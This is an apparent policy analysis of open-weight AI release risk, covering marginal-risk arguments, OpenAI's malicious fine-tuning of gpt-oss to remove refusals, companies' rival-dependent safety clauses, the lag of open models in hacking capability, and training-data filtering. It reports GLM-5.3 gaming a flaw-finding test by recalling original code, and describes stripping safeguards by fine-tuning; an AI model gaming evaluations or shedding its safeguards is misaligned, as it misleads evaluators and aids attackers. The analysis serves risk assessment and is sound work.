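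A complete assessment would not settle whether to release a model either, because the six steps leave out the benefits of releasing it, the drawbacks of withholding it and any unforeseen dangers. A comparison made on release day can also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example: its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical for anyone who gets past its safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. The paper recommends deciding in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation.

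### How small steps add up

The main objection to assessing models by their marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody has assessed. Suppose a beginner without AI has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous project. Five developers publish open-weight models one after another, each raising the chance by four percentage points. All five publish only if their model adds less than ten points, so every model meets the rule, and the chance rises to 22%.

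| Invented release | Beginner's chance of success | Points added since the previous release | Points added since before model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – |
| Model A | 6% | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 10% | 4 | 8 |
| Model C | 14% | 4 | 12 |
| Model D | 18% | 4 | 16 |
| Model E | 22% | 4 | 20 |

Each model passes when its developer compares it with the previous one. Together, the models raise a beginner's chance of success from 2% to 22%, an increase the rule would have forbidden for any single model. If 1,000 beginners tried each year, 220 would succeed instead of 20, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model accounted for only 40 of the additional 200.

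This problem gets worse when developers count releases that have not happened yet. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that neither has published. If each assumes that the other will publish anyway, each concludes that its own release would add no risk. Both then publish, and the risk rises.

One reply is to keep the baseline fixed. In the example, a developer who measured from before model A would see that model C breaks the rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, so models released since then do not make the threshold harder to reach.

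A fixed baseline can also mislead. Once models A, B and C are public, withholding model D would leave the chance of success at 14%, not return it to 2%. A developer needs both figures, because the fixed baseline measures how dangerous the situation has become, while the comparison with the previous release measures what one more model would change.

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can also reply that risk can go down. If laboratories screened orders for dangerous materials more carefully after model B, a beginner's chance of success might fall even as models improved. Kapoor and colleagues include new defences in their assessment for this reason. But somebody has to check whether the defences are keeping pace with the models, and a developer who looks only at the risk added by the latest model has little reason to do so.

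### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the clearest practical use of marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Until then, developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because a determined attacker can modify the model before using it. They therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could, a process they called *malicious fine-tuning*. They never published that version.

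The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost no requests. They then trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on challenges from hacking contests.

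For comparison, the team tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's proprietary model o3. In biology it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most a misuser might get from a proprietary service. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. The table shows how the hostile version of gpt-oss performed.

| Test | Against o3 | Against open models |
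|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
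| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the outside tests. Results varied by test, so a single average would have hidden the one internal test on which gpt-oss clearly led the other open models. The hostile version did better than human experts at writing long answers but worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

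In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little because gpt-oss had never refused these tests. It usually failed because of problems such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker might manage that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would find it hard to make them on someone else's live system without being noticed.

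OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that oversees the company's safety rules, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after hostile training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The company decided that the marginal risk was small and published the weights.

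OpenAI did not give the other open models the hostile training or tools it gave gpt-oss, so its comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added. But its training data were limited and its tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence about marginal risk. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and ban them, but it cannot do this with people who download gpt-oss. An open model that is less capable than o3 could still add risk by helping people who had failed to get around o3's safeguards.

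Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could gradually bring the frontier to High or Critical levels without any single release being a clear leap, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The argument from available models also appears in the companies' rules for their proprietary models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a section on what happens if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

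- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Its conditions are stricter than the memo's argument, since OpenAI would need a confirmed case and would have to tell the public. But the promise to remain more protective means little if the rival has published open weights, because almost any safeguards on OpenAI's service would then be stronger. The protection would then depend on OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, measured from a level the rival had just raised.

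OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), so the clause may change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in making the company's promises depend on what other developers do. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep the risk from its models acceptably low. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops that implied commitment. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

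Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes keeping its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. An appendix lists commitments that depend on what competitors do. The two that involve delay apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

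| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
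| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Version 3.4, which Anthropic dated 8 July 2026, still includes an appendix on competitors. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay if competitors have equally capable models and weak safeguards, which is when a company is most likely to argue that its own restraint would be pointless.

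Version 3.0 puts some limits on the use of marginal risk. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems. If a marginal comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer. Anthropic also has to describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent to the promise about absolute risk, and that promise is the most direct answer in either policy to the accumulation objection.

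### Realism and erosion

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund came to support the change after an initially negative reaction. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred a company to admit its limits rather than make promises it won't keep. The old policy also contained an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on that exception, it would have had a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't.

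Williams and Freund also pointed out drawbacks to the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not follow. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted intense public scrutiny, but a report explaining why Anthropic is going ahead despite high risk will attract less. Eleven other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

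That influence is a problem for the reasoning behind these clauses. A company that calculates only what its own model adds assumes that its competitors will not react. If eleven companies follow its example when it lowers a safeguard, the effect of its decision includes what they do, and a comparison of two models leaves that out.

The clauses are still more realistic than an unconditional promise, and OpenAI's would not necessarily start a race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed it could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain safer than the other. But a third developer with no safeguards could lower the minimum for both. If that developer ran a proprietary service, it might add safeguards later, and OpenAI would lose its reason for the exception. If it had published weights, the unsafe model would stay available permanently,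 and OpenAI's clause does not provide for restoring the safeguards the company had lowered.

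## The lag in cyber capability and the time it gives defenders

Restricting access to a model gives defenders lead time only until an open model can do the same things. How much they can fix by then depends on how far open models lag behind restricted ones in hacking specifically, and on how quickly fixes reach the computers that need them.

### The British tests of July 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave its first public estimate of the lag. AISI tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out.

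Both models attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Of these, 18 suit a technically minded person with little security training and 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience. Another 19 require three to ten years' experience, and the last 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

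At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. That is a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In one called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the steps run from exploring the network to stealing data, and the later ones take longer and require more specialised knowledge. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore done less than half the work.

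Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when new.

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shrunk, but it is unclear by how much, because the two ranges overlap slightly and the new one covers only two models.

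CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the result for narrow tasks. It also rated GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (another name for Zhipu AI), as similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in general capability. GLM-5.2 was therefore about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability.

It is less clear why the lag was longer on the simulated attack. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark of Anthropic suggests that the weakness is general, and that open models can look strong on separate skills but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain such a long task. AISI also has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and treats the comparison between ranges as weaker evidence.

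The open models were cheaper to use. At the developers' listed prices, a 100-million-token run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But extra attempts help only if some succeed, and on a real network every failure risks alerting the owner. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

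The study also came too early to show whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose jumps in hacking ability in April were among the largest AISI had ever measured.

### Kimi K3 a week after its launch

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between the two dates. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best proprietary models had done so in six and seven.

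The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into an *exploit*, a working attack. Carnegie Mellon University built the test from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model can reach 16 milestones, from getting the faulty code to run to running any code the attacker wants.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2's 24% but significantly lower than the leading American models. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

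American models also differ a lot on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published scores of 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. In those results GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, slightly less than in the joint assessment, so differences of a few points between the two sets of results mean little. Kimi K3 was thus fairly close to GPT-5.5 but far behind Mythos Preview, though both American models were about three months old.

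The lag can be much shorter when measured by the simulated attack, The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, 100 days before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the first open model to complete the attack at least once. By this measure, the lag was just over three months.

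One success in ten is weak evidence, since it fits a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. But the short lag and the poor exploit results can both be right, because the tasks differ. The Last Ones contains a path of flaws that its designers planted, whereas Chrome is among the most carefully defended programs. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The owners of such systems had less time to prepare than the makers of Chrome.

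### GLM-5.3 and the narrowing gap in exploits

On 14 August Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained it specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu AI decided to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because of the model's capability. Zhipu AI reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both on ExploitBench.

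Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had refused to release generally. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic gains when customers worry about open competitors, but this result also makes its restricted model look less exceptional.

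The difference was again bigger in longer attacks. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* describes this as Irregular's strongest result for an open model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate test, though the scenarios were not identical.

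Irregular also found a fault in a common test of these skills, in which testers insert a flaw into well-known open-source code and ask the model to find it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed some of the original code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, so such tests may overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen proprietary models do the same, so the effect on estimates of the lag could be small.

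On 16 October Epoch AI published an estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind proprietary models on an index of cyber benchmarks. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, according to Reuters. Part of the difference may arise because the two organisations counted back from different dates. Four months before GLM-5.3's release is late April, and six to seven months before Epoch's estimate is mid-March to mid-April. If Epoch counted back from October, both organisations judged GLM-5.3 level with proprietary models from nearly the same time.

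The table shows how much the answer depends on the measure. It assumes that Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement.

| Measure | Open model | Proprietary model or frontier it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Average progress in the simulated attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
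| Simulated attack completed at least once (AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | just over 3 months |
| Complete Chrome exploits (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | almost 5 months |
| Cyber capability overall (CAISI) | GLM-5.3 | frontier of spring 2026 | about 4 months |
| Index of cyber benchmarks (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | earlier frontier | 6 to 7 months |

### Models tested without extra tuning

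These figures may understate what attackers could do with open models. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and it acknowledged that its results probably understate their ability slightly. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, but an attacker could remove them, give the model better tools and train it further on hacking.

How much attackers would gain by giving an open model extra cybersecurity training is uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could and found that such training helped very little. But gpt-oss was a weaker model than Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, whose training included practice on security tasks. Between June and August 2026, Zhipu AI's models went from producing no complete Chrome exploits in joint British and American tests to producing one in every eight attempts in Anthropic's tests. Few attackers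 could pay for training on that scale, though a government could.

When comparing open and proprietary models, AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. GLM-5.2, an open model, refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Someone with bad intentions might therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger proprietary one that blocks the request.

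Proprietary models have since improved again. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no attack route planted by its designers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

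The test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching, some of Windows' protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, OpenAI's best publicly known model went from never succeeding to always succeeding in one generation. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so it is unknown how long open models will take to do the same.

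### How much of the lag defenders can use

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called a similar idea the *adaptation buffer*. A dangerous ability first appears in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap and widespread. Toner argues that society should use the time in between to prepare for its spread, because trying to keep the ability scarce permanently is unlikely to work.

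The buffer is useful only if it is longer than the preparations. For software flaws, the *usable window* is what remains after the repairs:

**usable window = date an open model matches the capability − date defenders got it − time to find, fix and install repairs**

A negative result means that attackers have the capability before the repairs are in place. One example is the ability to build complete exploits for Chrome, which GLM-5.3 matched on Anthropic's test. The example uses a hypothetical 90 days for a defender to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair installed. The access dates are real and come from Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview and its successors.

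| Defender | Access from | Days until GLM-5.3's weights | Usable window after 90 days of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original partner | 7 April | 143 | 53 days |
| Organisation admitted in the first expansion | 2 June | 87 | −3 days |
| Security team first admitted in October | 6 October | −39 | −129 days |

Anthropic's original partners finish with almost eight weeks to spare. The organisations it admitted in June finish three days late, and the security team in the last row starts more than five weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. The lag between models is the same for all three. A defender more concerned about simple attacks on a neglected network has until the release of Kimi K3's weights. If Moonshot AI met its 27 July deadline, every figure in the last two columns falls by 32 days.

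Defenders can't calculate in advance how much time they have, because nobody knows when an open model will match a proprietary model's capability. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos in 6 to 12 months. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in under three months.

The formula also treats all repairs as one job, whereas a large organisation has thousands of flaws and fixes some long before others. A short or even negative window can still be useful if the defender first fixes the flaws that would do the most damage.

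Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much a well-prepared defender can do. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws, which it repaired in Firefox 148. It then found 271 more with an early version of Mythos Preview and repaired them in Firefox 150, according to its post *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security repairs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

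*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes these results both to a better model and to large improvements in how Mozilla's engineers directed the models and filtered out false alarms.

Mozilla is optimistic about the long run. An attacker needs only one flaw, and in the past could spend months of expert work looking for it, while defenders could not search everywhere with the same care. If a model makes searching much easier, defenders can find nearly everything an attacker could find. This argument assumes that defenders search first and that their repairs reach users. Mozilla had early access, expert staff and a product that can update itself, but few organisations have all three.

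### When a repair reveals the flaw

Even when defenders find a flaw first, the repair can show attackers where it was. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of security flaws private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. But the code of its Firefox browser is public, so anyone can see a repair as soon as an engineer adds it, often before users receive the update.

On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI published a study of this interval. Its researchers told GLM-5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and let it read the public changes made since that version. For each of six Firefox releases, the model produced a working attack that could read files on a victim's computer after the victim opened a web page. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The releases dated from 17 September to 26 October, and each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась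 вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study.

Each attack relied on both published repairs and a flaw that nobody had made public, which GLM-5.3 found independently each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed, although a stronger model might succeed.

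The study suggests that the usable window for flaws in public code can close on the day a repair appears, because an attacker who can read the repair doesn't need a model good enough to find the flaw unaided. The defender then has perhaps a day or two to install it. Rapid repair by Mozilla and others also makes more repairs public at once. Epoch's researchers therefore recommend shortening the time between publishing and delivering a repair, and not publishing repairs together if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

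### Whether defenders will use the time

Many organisations cannot install security fixes within a day or two. In *a year to fix security*, a blog post from September 2026, the programmer jyn argues that models can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that installing the fixes is the hard part. The post concludes that the programmes giving defenders early access are running out of time. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital has more trouble changing its systems than a criminal gang has changing its methods. He says that ransomware gangs change tactics in a week.

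Official advice supports this pessimism. After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't repair or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he acknowledged none of this was new. An organisation that has ignored the same advice for years may still ignore it when given four more months.

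This weakens the case for lead time where systems are old and budgets are small, but much less where one company can repair a product for all its users. A few hundred repairs to a browser or an operating system protect very large numbers of people, even those who have never heard of Mythos Preview, if their machines update automatically.

In late June, the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and built no complete exploits in the joint tests. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued on 26 June that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking models from malicious users, which was premature on the evidence of the time. The claim was much stronger for exploits by the end of August, but in the two months between, defenders with access to Mythos Preview could still repair flaws that no open model could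 have exploited as well.

The window can also close before any open model catches up, because a proprietary model gives defenders an advantage only while its safeguards hold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. The strongest safeguards were improving, however, and for some kinds of harmful request, one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. The first date in the formula should therefore be the day attackers first gain the capability, whether from an open model, a proprietary model with broken safeguards or stolen weights.

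A capable open model also helps defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI have turned away. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop many more. A hospital without access to Mythos Preview can begin searching for flaws only when an open model matches it, though attackers start on the same day.

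### What biology tests have and have not measured

Defenders would find a lag much harder to use in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, yet authorisation still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. A lag of four to seven months would end before a comparable effort had produced a vaccine. Defenders could still use the time to prepare some defences that work against many threats, such as the screening of orders for dangerous genetic material, but not to develop a specific cure.

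The length of the lag in biology is unclear. AISI's report on trends contains some of the best evidence on proprietary models. The leading models first outscored experts with doctorates on open-ended biology questions in 2024; the experts scored 38%. The models have since become up to 90% better than human experts at advising people whose laboratory experiments have gone wrong. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment if they used a leading model as well as the internet. The report doesn't give any of these results separately for open models.

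CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not measure how useful they would be.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 measured ability in biology, but those models date from 2025, and the comparison tested knowledge and written advice, not laboratory work by beginners. If open models trailed in biology by the four to eight months that AISI reports for general capability, by mid-2026 they would have reached the level of proprietary models in late 2025. But the lag in biology may differ, since the lag in hacking ranged from three to seven months depending on the task.

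## What developers of open models can still do

A developer that publishes weights has to finish most of its safety work beforehand. If it later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can warn people, ask websites to stop hosting the model and release a safer successor, but it can't change the copies people already have. To release an open model responsibly, a developer has to estimate the worst that anyone could do with the model, including altered versions, and publish only if it can accept that outcome.

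### What publication removes

A developer can monitor use, apply filters, ban users and withdraw a model only on its own servers. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, in October 2026. According to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), it warned companies that the protections on its own service would not automatically carry over to a model they ran themselves, so they would have to add their own. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on the model has good reason to follow this advice, but someone who downloads it to write malware does not.

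A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals and the gaps in its knowledge. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, but refusals still have some value because many people use open models unaltered through a hosting company. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests across three public tests, which it says is the highest rate among open models. That figure applies to the model as released and is a poor guide to how an altered copy would behave.

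Refusals also work badly when the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral advertises that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a test of hacking skill, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Mistral presents this as a benefit to defenders, but an attacker who describes the same work as an exercise would benefit too.

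### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A refusal hides knowledge that the model still has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer could keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text, and removed documents on sensitive biology from the training data of some of them. Their full filter has three steps:

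1. Compile a list of technical terms. The team had another language model extract them from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology.
2. Search every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in, and more than nine in ten documents passed this way.
3. Give the remaining documents to a small classifier, a program trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell dangerous subjects from ordinary biology. Remove the ones it flags.

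The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had found. These made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5.0% there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, so a company that can pre-train a model has enough computing to filter its data too.

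The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half the questions correctly, compared with the quarter it would get right by guessing. The filtered models did badly on this test, and the team saw no decline in their unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Homeland Security News Wire's *Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* equates the 300 million tokens to as many as 25,000 scientific papers.

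This is the best result so far for a safeguard that survives publication, but 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models were originally trained on. A government or a well-funded group could use far more. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, so it might work out some of the missing facts from related science, which a small model could not.

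The filtered models could still use dangerous material that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. Finding the right material is a barrier for a beginner but not for an expert. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added *circuit breaking*, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It helped against supplied material, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the material.

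Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it. A model's scores on general science tests can stay the same while it becomes much less useful to a virologist. A developer could offer those users an unfiltered version through a service that checks who they are, but would then have to train and maintain two models.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Moonshot AI tried a similar approach with K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's launch post, explains that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot AI traced this to security material in the text it used between pre-training and the final stages, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

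The company then compared versions with and without these cuts, which developers rarely do in public. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. To solve a task, the model had to get its own code running on the target within three attempts. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

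The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, even though the extra training contained no material that Moonshot AI had identified as security-related. The most likely explanation is that attacking a program takes many of the same skills as repairing one. Knowledge of a particular virus is easier to isolate, because a model doesn't pick it up while learning to do something else.

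The experiment doesn't show how well a complete filter would work. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so anything K3 had learned about hacking was still there, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pre-training. Moonshot AI's comparison also covers only the model as released, and an outsider could add security tasks back through further training.

Moonshot AI says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The company says that K3.1 Pro is behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. This is a form of the marginal-risk argument, but the baseline is generous to Moonshot because attackers can't freely use the hacking skills of the strongest proprietary models.

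The scores published with K3.1 Pro include 74.7% on ExploitBench, the test of working attacks on Chrome's code, according to the table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, so K3.1 Pro did not advance the overall frontier. But it raised the best score among the open models in the table by 20 points, from GLM-5.3's 54.4%. It also scored higher than the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, although the two tests may have used different settings.

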